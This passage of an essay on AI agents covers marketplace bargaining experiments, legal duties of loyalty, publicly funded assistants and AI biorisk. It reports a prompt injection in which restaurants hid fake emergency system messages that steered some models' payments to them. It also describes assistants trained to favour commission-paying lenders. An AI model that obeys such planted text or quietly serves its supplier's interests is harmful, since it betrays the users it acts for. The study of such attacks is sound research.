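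where *P* is the price, *V* is twice the average price of what the customer wanted, and *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't. If a customer wants a plate of flautas that costs $10 on average, with live music, paying $9 for both gives a gain of $11. Paying $9 at a restaurant with no music gives a loss of $9.

Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results generally made the outcome worse still. Going from 3 search results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, doing so between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and rarely accepted the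 third. If the neighbours' agents behaved like this, the venue's owner could make an early offer of 5.01 and keep almost all the surplus.

Some agents were easy to deceive. A restaurant could add text to its description that imitated an emergency system message and warned customers' agents away from its rivals. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all payments to the business that planted such hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every trick the researchers tried. Commercial models mostly served customers better than small open ones, though OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o at ordering from restaurants. Bansal and colleagues gave all the customers in a market the same model, so they did not test strong agents against weak ones. The customers were also simulated, so they could not notice a loss.

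Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to negotiate. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend in an online market, and nobody could step in. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one its buyer already owned.

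The company ran three more versions of the same market. In two, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, so people with Haiku could not make up for the weaker model with tougher instructions.

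The people who lost out showed little sign of noticing. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and ranked the runs after seeing both sets of results. Seventeen preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. In a group this small, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so some of them may have sensed a difference too small to show up in a survey of this size. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues for small sums.

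Even so, the result is a problem for Krier's reliance on competition. Many of these people preferred the weaker agent's results even though they could compare their outcomes side by side, which customers in an ordinary market rarely can. As with Muse, customers do not leave a supplier over a loss they can't see. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer blunders, but that does not help someone whose opponent has a newer one too. Independent tests that publish how much users lose with each agent would do more for competition than easy switching alone.

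### Rights, wealth and threats

Even perfectly matched agents would have to bargain from an initial assignment of rights. In the example, the neighbours began with a right to quiet and received at least 200 a night between them. Had the owner begun with a right to make noise, they would have had to pay him 300 to close early, more than the 200 that quiet is worth to them. The venue stays open late in both cases, but in the second the neighbours receive no compensation for the noise.

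Who holds the right at the start can change the outcome as well as the payments. People often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. If each neighbour would pay 5 for quiet but wants 8 to give it up, the venue closes when the neighbours hold the right, because they would demand 320 and the venue is worth only 300 to its owner. It stays open when the owner holds the right, because the neighbours would offer only 200. Krier acknowledges this effect and leaves open whether agents should correct it. He calls the choice of starting rights constitutional, and would begin with those that courts have already established and change them through democratic politics. That is sensible, but a large decision must still be made centrally. Bargainers also have no right to trade some interests. The parents in the custody case could not let the richer one buy the children's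 time, however efficiently their agents settled on a price.

Wealth affects what people will accept. In a poorer street the 40 neighbours might settle for 2 each, so a developer choosing between two sites would put the noise where people most need the money. Krier makes a similar point about a poor farmer who sells pollution rights because he needs cash. He hopes that 10,000 residents' agents could instantly form a coalition and name a single price for a factory's smoke. A coalition would help the residents get a larger share of the factory's gains, but they would still need the money just as much. He also proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents, much as Sweden's vouchers pay for schools.

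Making bargaining easier also makes threats easier. Suppose the owner has the right to make noise and announces that he will install louder speakers, which are worth 20 a night to him and would cost each of the 40 neighbouring households another 5. Together the neighbours would pay up to 200 to stop him, so he has a reason to make the announcement even if he never wanted the speakers. Extracting money from 40 households one at a time is tedious for a person but easy for an agent. Krier's agents are not allowed to help with crimes, but this threat is to do something legal. Somebody other than the bargainers would have to write a rule limiting which harms an owner may charge people to avoid.

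Krier does not rely on bargaining to prevent violence. He says people should not negotiate with someone who intends to release a pathogen, and he leaves such dangers to the state, which would also run the courts that enforce contracts. But a state that can enforce contracts can also break its own. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that rulers cannot credibly promise not to use their power later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier answers that public records of agents' deals would make theft and bribery easier to see, and that automated audits could help catch corrupt officials. Those measures depend on exposure hurting the government, and it may hurt less if Drago and Laine are right that governments will need their citizens less.

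### Handing one's judgement to an adviser

An agent that advises its owner every day helps to form the wishes it is meant to serve. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, told Wiblin in February 2026 that he expects people to hand over more of their decisions to AI. He expects them to accept guidance happily on the many questions where they have no strong view, and to trust their AI advisers more over time. A handful of companies currently decide what those advisers are like.

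Buterin's stewards show how this could happen without any deception. Suppose a member of a DAO decides one vote in 50 herself, after reading her steward's summary of the arguments. After 500 votes, her record contains 10 of her own decisions and 490 of the steward's. If the steward learned from the whole record, it would mostly be learning from its own decisions. Designers could avoid that by training it only on votes she cast herself, and by occasionally asking her to vote before she sees its summary. But frequent agreement between her and the steward would still be hard to interpret, because its earlier summaries may have shaped her views.

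MacAskill would give advisers mild prosocial drives rather than have them simply obey. They would prompt people to think about others or about their own longer-term aims, but wouldn't promote a particular moral view. Wiblin objected that many people would find it creepy to use an assistant that weighed their requests against a plan to improve them, particularly if its makers held values they disliked. MacAskill replied that some nudges are better for people by their own standards, if they reflect. A user can argue with an adviser that openly says she is being unfair to her brother, but not with one that silently omits the draft that would have hurt him.

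Krier wants an agent's alignment to follow its owner as the owner changes. This gives no protection when the agent itself caused the change, because it will then faithfully pursue wishes it helped create. Using one company's model for advice and another's for voting would at least prevent a single company from shaping a person's views and then acting on them, provided the two models had not picked up the same leanings in training.

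## Legal duties of loyalty and public supply

Krier relies on customers to drop agents that serve them badly, but many people in Project Deal didn't notice that their agents had served them badly. Lawyers have a legal duty of loyalty, so clients don't have to rely only on their own ability to spot a disloyal one, and some writers would extend similar protection to people who use AI. Some proposals would also have the public pay for assistants or build them, so that nobody goes without.

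### Agents for users and agents for platforms

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent. A *platform agent* takes tasks from a user, but a company such as Amazon or Google controls it and designs it to serve the company's interests. An *agent advocate* represents only its user and would run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

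They compare the platforms with other go-betweens. A lawyer represents one side. A matchmaker goes back and forth between two, and so does a platform, but the platform takes a cut and decides how the two sides may meet. eBay, for instance, blocks users who try to swap contact details. A platform agent would have more power than a website because it would know its user as well as a close friend does and choose most of what she sees. It would also be harder to leave.

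Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because the platforms already have the users, the data and the money to buy rivals. They propose several measures to change this:

- Democratic governments would fund open models and affordable computing power, so that advocates don't depend on the goodwill of Meta or the Chinese government.
- Competition regulators would stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and might make them offer those agents a direct connection.
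- Users could take their data with them to another supplier.
- Agents would carry credentials stating what they can do, who answers for them and perhaps whether they owe their user a duty of loyalty.
- Clearinghouses, modelled on the systems behind online payments, would check agents' transactions for fraud and collusion and give victims some means of redress.

With credentials, a user could tell her agent to deal only with agents of similar ability. That would have protected the people in Project Deal who had the weaker model, but left them with fewer people to trade with.

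Kapoor and colleagues discuss most of the proposal's obvious difficulties. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent is loyal, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and a company that starts with loyal agents may later be tempted to turn them into platform agents. They think agents have a better chance than those earlier attempts because an agent can gather a user's feeds from several social networks in one place, so the user can leave a platform without persuading friends to move. They go too far in claiming that advocates, with suitable safeguards, would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that nobody would be worse off. Platforms would lose money, and so might free websites that depend on advertising, unless agents paid those websites small sums instead. Clearinghouses would also hold a great deal of information and could shut people out of the market, even if they did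 only one job.

### What a lawyer or trustee owes

A *fiduciary* is someone who must put another person's interests ahead of his own within their relationship. Lawyers owe this duty to clients, and trustees owe it to beneficiaries. The English case of Keech v Sandford (1726) shows how strict the duty can be. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have renewed it. It is simpler to forbid the conflict of interest than to ask whether each trustee has done harm, because the court would have to rely on evidence that the trustee controls.

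Anthony Aguirre, who also criticised Meta's plan, helped apply this idea to AI. *AI loyalty* (2020), which he wrote with several colleagues, calls a system loyal to the degree that it is designed to minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent and put users' interests first. It considers ways of encouraging this, from market pressure to strong regulation. *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021) turns the idea into a framework for governing AI, starting from the protections that law and custom already attach to professional relationships.

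Lawyers and trustees differ in how far they follow instructions. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes two legal models of loyalty. In the first, the fiduciary obeys the beneficiary, and in the second, he uses his own discretion to serve her best interests. An assistant built on the first model is close to intent-aligned in Christiano's sense. One built on the second may overrule its user for her own good, so a legislature that adopts a duty of loyalty has to say which model it means.

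The duty of loyalty falls on the supplier, since a court can't fine a model. Lange would have suppliers separate the staff who try to keep users engaged from those who decide how the assistant is trained and tested. That would help with conflicts over advertising and engagement, but it is harder to remove the conflict that arises when one supplier serves opposing sides. A law firm generally can't act for both parents in a custody dispute, whereas a large AI supplier may well serve both, and perhaps the judge's clerk too. A strict reading of the lawyer's rule would forbid this. Regulators would more plausibly let the supplier serve everyone, provided that it kept their information separate and had no stake in who won.

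### A loan with a commission

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to find her a five-year loan of £10,000. Two of the three lenders pay the assistant's supplier a commission of £300.

| Lender | Total she repays | Commission | Her cost if she receives the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 7% | £11,881 | none | £11,881 |
| B, at 7.5% | £12,023 | £300 | £11,723 |
| C, at 9% | £12,455 | £300 | £12,155 |

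A loyal assistant recommends Lender A. Suppose instead that the supplier's training has led the assistant to treat each pound of commission as worth 50 pence of the borrower's money. The commission then counts for £150, which just outweighs the £142 she would save with Lender A, so the assistant recommends Lender B. It still avoids Lender C, and the borrower gets a decent loan and has no reason to complain. A slight bias mainly affects close decisions, where users are least likely to notice it.

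The simplest rule would require the supplier to disclose the commission, but the borrower would probably click "I agree" and take the loan. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* argues that consent alone does not satisfy a fiduciary duty, because the designer also controls how the system asks for it. A stricter rule would make the supplier give her the commission. Lender B would then be her cheapest option, at £11,723, and the assistant could recommend it honestly.

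If the supplier earned the same commission whichever lender she chose, it would have no reason to favour one, but it would still earn nothing by advising her not to borrow. Charging her a flat subscription instead would remove that conflict too. She might also ask for the lowest monthly payment. Spreading Lender A's loan over seven years would cut her payments from £198 to £151 a month but cost her almost £800 more in total. An obedient assistant would explain this and then do as she asked, while a best-interests assistant might refuse.

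*Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, particularly in finance and healthcare. Courts might not impose one without new legislation. In Hopcraft v Close Brothers (August 2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers owed them no fiduciary duty because the dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was 55 per cent of what he paid for credit. A supplier that advertises an assistant as acting for its user looks more like a fiduciary than a car dealer does, but it could say in its terms of service that it isn't one.

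Enforcing a duty also requires someone to detect breaches. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* points out that a promise of loyalty in the terms of service is not enough if the product behaves otherwise. Assistants are easier to test than human brokers in one respect, because an inspector can present the same customer twice. She could send the loan request many times, then move the commission from Lender B to Lender A and repeat the requests. If the recommendations changed, the commission was influencing them. The test works only if the supplier can't tell the inspector from a customer.

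### When several disloyal suppliers are enough

Competition might protect the borrower even if no supplier is loyal. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that a user can do almost as well with several biased suppliers as with one perfectly aligned supplier, if the suppliers' biases roughly cancel out.

In their model, each supplier first fixes how its AI will converse. The user, who knows how each AI responds, consults them and chooses an action. Let *u* be what an outcome is worth to her, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *U*<sub>1</sub> to *U*<sub>*k*</sub> be what it is worth to each of the *k* suppliers. The condition is that for every action and every state of the world,

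|*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*U*<sub>*k*</sub> + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*,

where the weights *w* are not negative and add up to 1, *c* is a constant and *ε* is the largest error. The set of all such weighted averages is called the *convex hull* of the suppliers' utilities, so the user's utility has to lie close to it, apart from a constant.

Suppose each of three suppliers gains 0.3 when the borrower chooses the lender that sponsors it, and otherwise wants what is best for her.

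| Loan chosen | Worth to borrower | Supplier sponsored by A | Supplier sponsored by B | Supplier sponsored by C | Average minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Each supplier prefers its own sponsor's loan, but subtracting 0.1 from the average of the suppliers' preferences gives exactly the borrower's preferences, so *ε* is zero. Collina and colleagues give a similar example in which a doctor consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies.

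Their first theorem is that in any Nash equilibrium, where no supplier can gain by changing its approach alone, the user's expected utility is at most 2*ε* below what a perfectly aligned supplier would give her. It assumes that such a supplier could tell her enough to identify her best action. The proof is that if one supplier switched to telling her everything useful, she would choose her best action, whichever supplier it was. In equilibrium no supplier would gain from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise either. Apart from a constant, that average is within *ε* of her own utility, so her utility could rise by at most 2*ε*.

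The result fails to protect her when the biases don't cancel. If Lender A sponsors nobody, as in the earlier case, only the suppliers sponsored by B and C remain. The best average of their utilities has an error of 0.075, so the theorem limits her loss only to 0.15. Loan B is 0.1 worse for her than loan A, so the theorem no longer rules out an equilibrium in which she takes B. She might still learn about loan A, but competition doesn't guarantee it.

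A bias that all suppliers share is worse. If every supplier gains 0.3 whenever she borrows from anyone, no choice of weights can remove that bias. The error is 0.15, and she could lose up to 0.3 compared with not borrowing. The same problem arises if all suppliers want her attention or her personal data. Suppliers that collude or start from the same base model may also share biases.

The theorem also holds only if the user knows how each AI responds and can interpret its answers correctly, which is a lot to expect. Collina and colleagues prove two other versions. In one, she follows a simpler rule and makes some mistakes. In the other, she tries every supplier, works out which would serve her best on average and uses only that one. This last version is closest to how people choose a product, but she must be able to tell which supplier serves her best.

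To test the condition, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using a written prompt that stood in for a person's values. They then rephrased the prompt 100 times to imitate slightly misaligned AI systems. The best blend of these systems was substantially closer to the original than any single one, and a test on film ratings gave a similar result. This is fair evidence that random errors cancel, but little evidence that commercial biases would, since companies that sell advertising all have reasons to err in the same direction.

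Duties of loyalty are therefore most useful against biases that suppliers share, such as wanting every customer to borrow. Where suppliers' biases conflict, competition may deal with them well enough without an inspector. The measures Kapoor and colleagues propose would help competition by making it easier to consult several agents or switch to another.

### Shares of compute and universal basic AI

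A duty of loyalty doesn't help people who can't afford an assistant. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman suggested that universal basic compute might be more useful than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs a future OpenAI model, which they could use, sell or give to a cause such as cancer research. In a February 2025 essay, he wrote that OpenAI was open to strange-sounding ideas such as giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget".

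Altman has not said how large each person's share would be or who would pay for it. If a million AI chips were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would get about 11 seconds of one chip's time a day. That time would go further than it sounds because a chip can answer many people at once, but it would not be enough to run an agent all day. Unlike bidders in Meta's proposed auction, everyone would start with something to sell. But the poorest people would have the strongest reason to sell their shares, and those who did would have a small income and no assistant. The shares would also lose their value if whoever runs the data centres stopped honouring them.

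Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, calls his version universal basic AI. Through a later company, Intelligent Internet, he proposes free assistants for everyone, built on open models. Sales of a new digital currency would pay for the computing power. The company has published an open-source agent and a small medical model, which people can keep using whatever happens to the company. The free service is less certain to last, because a fall in the currency's price would reduce funding just when people who had lost money on the currency might need help most.

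### National subscriptions

Governments can also buy assistants for their citizens. In 2025 Altman and the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, discussed a deal to give everyone in the country ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's standard paid plan. Mitchell (2025), in *Minister discussed £2bn deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents*, put the price at up to about £2 billion, citing the Guardian. That is roughly £29 for each of some 69 million residents, far less than a year's subscription normally costs. Because of the cost, the government never seriously considered the idea, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGPT Plus for all*.

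Malta went ahead on a smaller scale. According to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026), citizens and residents aged 14 or over can log in with their electronic identity and take a free course of about two hours. Those who finish get a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot. GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?* reports that 46.5 per cent of the population already used generative AI, and that the authority in charge wanted people to use it responsibly rather than just use it more.

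Everyone in Malta may apply to the Maltese scheme, but most people don't have an assistant through it. By November 2026 about 50,000 people had applied for the course and 32,000 had finished it, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Those who finished are under 6 per cent of the roughly 574,000 residents counted by Engadget's *OpenAI is offering ChatGPT Plus to citizens of Malta for a year*. At the American price of $20 a month, their subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million a year. Nobody outside the deal knows what Malta pays, because the government refuses to publish its agreement with OpenAI and has offered to show it only to one opposition member, in confidence. Voters therefore can't judge whether the price is fair or what OpenAI may do with the service.

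Other governments are trying narrower versions. Abd. Halim (2026) reported in *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* that Malaysia is adding 100,000 free AI subscriptions for young people. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (September 2026), OpenAI waives licence fees of $15 per user a month for American federal, state, local and tribal governments and halves their usage charges. Officials who regulate OpenAI may then come to rely on its assistant for their daily work.

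South Korea's scheme is by far the largest. Kim (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, writes that no other country has attempted anything close. The services are due to launch on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will run them, and Korean models must make up at least half of each service. The programme will end in 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*.

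The South Korean government promises unlimited use, but its contribution is small. TechRadar's *Other governments will be watching this closely* reports that the government is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year, which is less than one second of a chip's time per person a day for 51 million people. 24tv.ua's *Південна Корея зробить штучний інтелект безкоштовним для всіх 52 мільйонів громадян* gives a 2027 budget of 250 billion won, or about €3 per resident. If many people use the service heavily, the companies will have to cover much of the cost themselves, and they will presumably want to earn it back. Naver, the country's largest internet company, declined to take part because of the tight deadlines and a requirement to use competitors' models.

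### Publicly built models

Switzerland built its own model, Apertus, which two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The institutions published the weights, the training code and an account of the training data, so outsiders can inspect much more than they can in most open-weight models. At four bits per parameter, the smaller version needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and runs on many ordinary laptops. The larger needs about 35 gigabytes, which is too much for Buterin's graphics chip.

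Anyone in the world may download Apertus for free. Its main weakness is that both versions performed much worse than the best commercial models when they came out. The Swiss public would have to keep paying for new versions to stop the gap from growing. TechRadar's writer similarly argues that South Korea's scheme would have taxpayers fund an endless race against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But a public model can be useful without winning that race, because a decent free alternative limits how badly commercial suppliers can treat their customers.

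| Proposal | Cost | Who is eligible | Status in late 2026 | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's share of compute | Not stated | Everyone on Earth | An idea | Whoever runs the data centres |
| Mostaque's universal basic AI | Free to users; sales of a digital currency | Everyone | Some open software, no universal service | Hosts, or investors who stop buying |
| ChatGPT Plus for the UK | About £2 billion | All residents | Discussed in 2025, never signed | OpenAI or the government |
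| Malta | Secret; about $240 a person at list price | Residents and citizens aged 14 or over who finish a course | Running, one year each | OpenAI, Microsoft or the government |
| South Korea | 250 billion won in 2027, plus chips | All citizens | Launch due on 15 December | The government or the three groups |
| Apertus | Free to download; public institutions paid | Anyone | Available | Nobody for downloaded copies; hosts for online use |

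### The state as supplier

A government can reach people whom companies neglect. In South Korea, Kakao will put its assistant into the messaging app that nearly everyone uses, SK Telecom's will work by phone call and text message, and KT will use its service network and digital literacy classes to help people who struggle with computers. From 2027 the government wants each resident to have a personal agent that can find benefits they are entitled to and fill in the applications. Reaching neglected people is probably the strongest case for public supply, because a private supplier earns little by telling a poor pensioner about a heating grant.

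However, the agent needs to know the pensioner's income, health and living arrangements to find the grant, and it might also learn that she did unreported work last winter. A loyal adviser would explain her options in confidence, but the state that pays for this agent also investigates benefit fraud. This conflict of interest is much like the one the commission creates in the loan case, with more serious consequences for the user. The Straits Times' *South Korea to launch free home-grown AI chatbot in 2026* quotes a presidential secretary who welcomes the scheme partly because it will allow "demand and data to accumulate". He was talking about building a domestic industry, but the data would also be useful for watching citizens.

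A government could also exert political control subtly, by choosing suppliers whose models avoid awkward subjects or by threatening before an election not to renew a contract. South Korea has some protection because three competing groups run the service and people can still use ChatGPT, which has about 23 million users there. In a country with one official assistant and a ban on foreign ones, universal access would let the government influence the advice available in every home.

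Mistakes are also more serious when they appear to come from the state. If a government assistant wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may take this as an official decision and never apply. Nik Kairinos, who runs a company that tests AI services, asked in TechRadar whether the government, the builder or both would be responsible for such harm. A law could settle this by making the government honour what its assistant tells people, or at least compensate those who relied on it.

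States already pay for advisers who oppose them. Public defenders are paid by the government to argue against its prosecutors, and this works because the law protects their clients' confidences and limits what the government may demand. Public assistants could have similar protection if an independent body ran them, their funding was fixed for several years, and the law banned passing conversations to tax or benefit offices without a court order. Vouchers of the kind Krier suggests would go further, since citizens could spend them on a supplier the government dislikes. A government could repeal all of these rules, but it could not take back copies of Apertus that people had already downloaded.

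## Dangerous uses when everyone has a capable assistant

No one can take back a downloaded copy of Apertus from a person who wants to kill people. This hardly matters with a model so far behind the best ones, but it would matter with a much stronger one. Suppliers who keep control of their models face a similar problem, because an assistant that tries to do what its principal wants will help a murderer commit murder. Better intent alignment makes this worse, because a more faithful assistant is more useful to the murderer.

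The objection that capable assistants would help people do harm is far more serious where one person could harm millions before anyone reacts. The police and the courts can respond to most crimes afterwards. For example, a father who uses his assistant to forge a letter harms one family and may well get caught.

### Bostrom's urn and Amodei's pocket genius

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks humanity was lucky that real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched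 uranium, which are very hard to produce.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

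The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm a single success does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years. He regards his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

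In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei supposes that engineers have solved alignment and that anyone can rent a genius-level AI that does what they ask, which is roughly the world these proposals aim for. He argues that people have rarely had both the ability and the motive to cause great harm. Someone able to release a plague is probably a disciplined biologist with a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill people lacks the skill. Amodei argues that giving everyone such an assistant would give the loner the biologist's skill.

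Amodei takes most seriously the objection that such people may not use their ability to make a disease, because it might infect them, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and the laboratory work takes months of patience. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and answers that most people don't want to do it. Amodei himself would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he won't rely on people lacking a motive that "only has to materialize once".

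### A hundred people among a billion

A simple model shows how much depends on each assumption. Suppose a billion people have a capable assistant and one in ten million of them is willing to attempt mass harm, which makes 100 people. If each has an independent chance *p* of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>.

| Each person's chance of success in a year | At least one success in a year | At least one in ten years | In a year, if only 50 people are willing |
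|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 5% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

These inputs are all invented. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean over 1,000 people in this example. Even with 1,000, a 0.1 per cent yearly chance for each person would make the overall yearly risk 63 per cent.

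The last column shows why reducing the number of willing people may not help much. Halving that number nearly halves the risk when success is rare, but makes almost no difference when success is easy. Because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, Bostrom guesses that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of this kind of risk.

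The model also treats attempts as independent, although most of these people would use one of a few assistants. If someone published a way to bypass a popular assistant's refusals, many attempts would become easier at once.

To succeed, an attacker has to get useful help, obtain the materials, avoid being stopped and overcome the victims' defences. If he has a one in three chance at each of these four stages, his chance of success is about 1.2 per cent. If 100 such people each try once a year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 71 per cent. Cutting the chance of passing any one stage to a tenth reduces this to about 12 per cent. A proposal can therefore do without assistants that refuse dangerous requests if it makes one of the other stages hard enough.

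| Proposal | What it mainly relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's access rules | Refusals and control of materials, backed by law | The list of restricted activities may grow long |
| Open release | Defence by the well-meaning majority | Owners can remove a model's refusals |
| Buterin | Defence, such as cleaner air and secure software | Nobody monitors a model on its owner's computer |
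| Drago and Laine | Screening of DNA orders, and defence | Each measure will sometimes fail |
| Meta | Refusals and monitoring, then control of materials and faster cures | A private mode would limit monitoring |
| Krier | Policing and deterrence by the state | Some attackers don't fear punishment |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Monitoring of agents' transactions | An attacker may need only advice |

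Refusals cost companies money and annoy users. Amodei says the classifiers that block answers about biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. No law requires companies to keep such classifiers, so he fears competitors will drop them to save money.

Control of materials has been weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. He noted in January that no US federal rule required suppliers to screen orders. By November the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. These controls help only when an attacker needs something scarce. In the world Bostrom imagines, attackers need only common materials, so the government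 would have to confiscate glass and batteries.

### What happened in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They set five tasks that together modelled how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, and offered no technical guidance. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

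Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

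The model can illustrate how that range would affect the yearly risk. If each of the 100 people had a 0.1 per cent chance without AI, the yearly risk would be about 10 per cent. Multiplying each person's chance by 0.74 lowers the risk to 7 per cent, while multiplying it by 1.4 raises the risk to 13 per cent, and by 2.62 to 23 per cent. An actual attack would be harder than the tasks in the trial, which left out acquiring the materials and setting up a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both models and users will improve.

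Results from computer-based tests are more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. Novices were evidently getting much less help from the models than they could provide.

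The laboratory result may have occurred because text can't teach manual skill or because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models are more accurate. The trial is therefore less reassuring about newer assistants. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that specialists risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Repeating the trial with current models would settle more of this than another written test.

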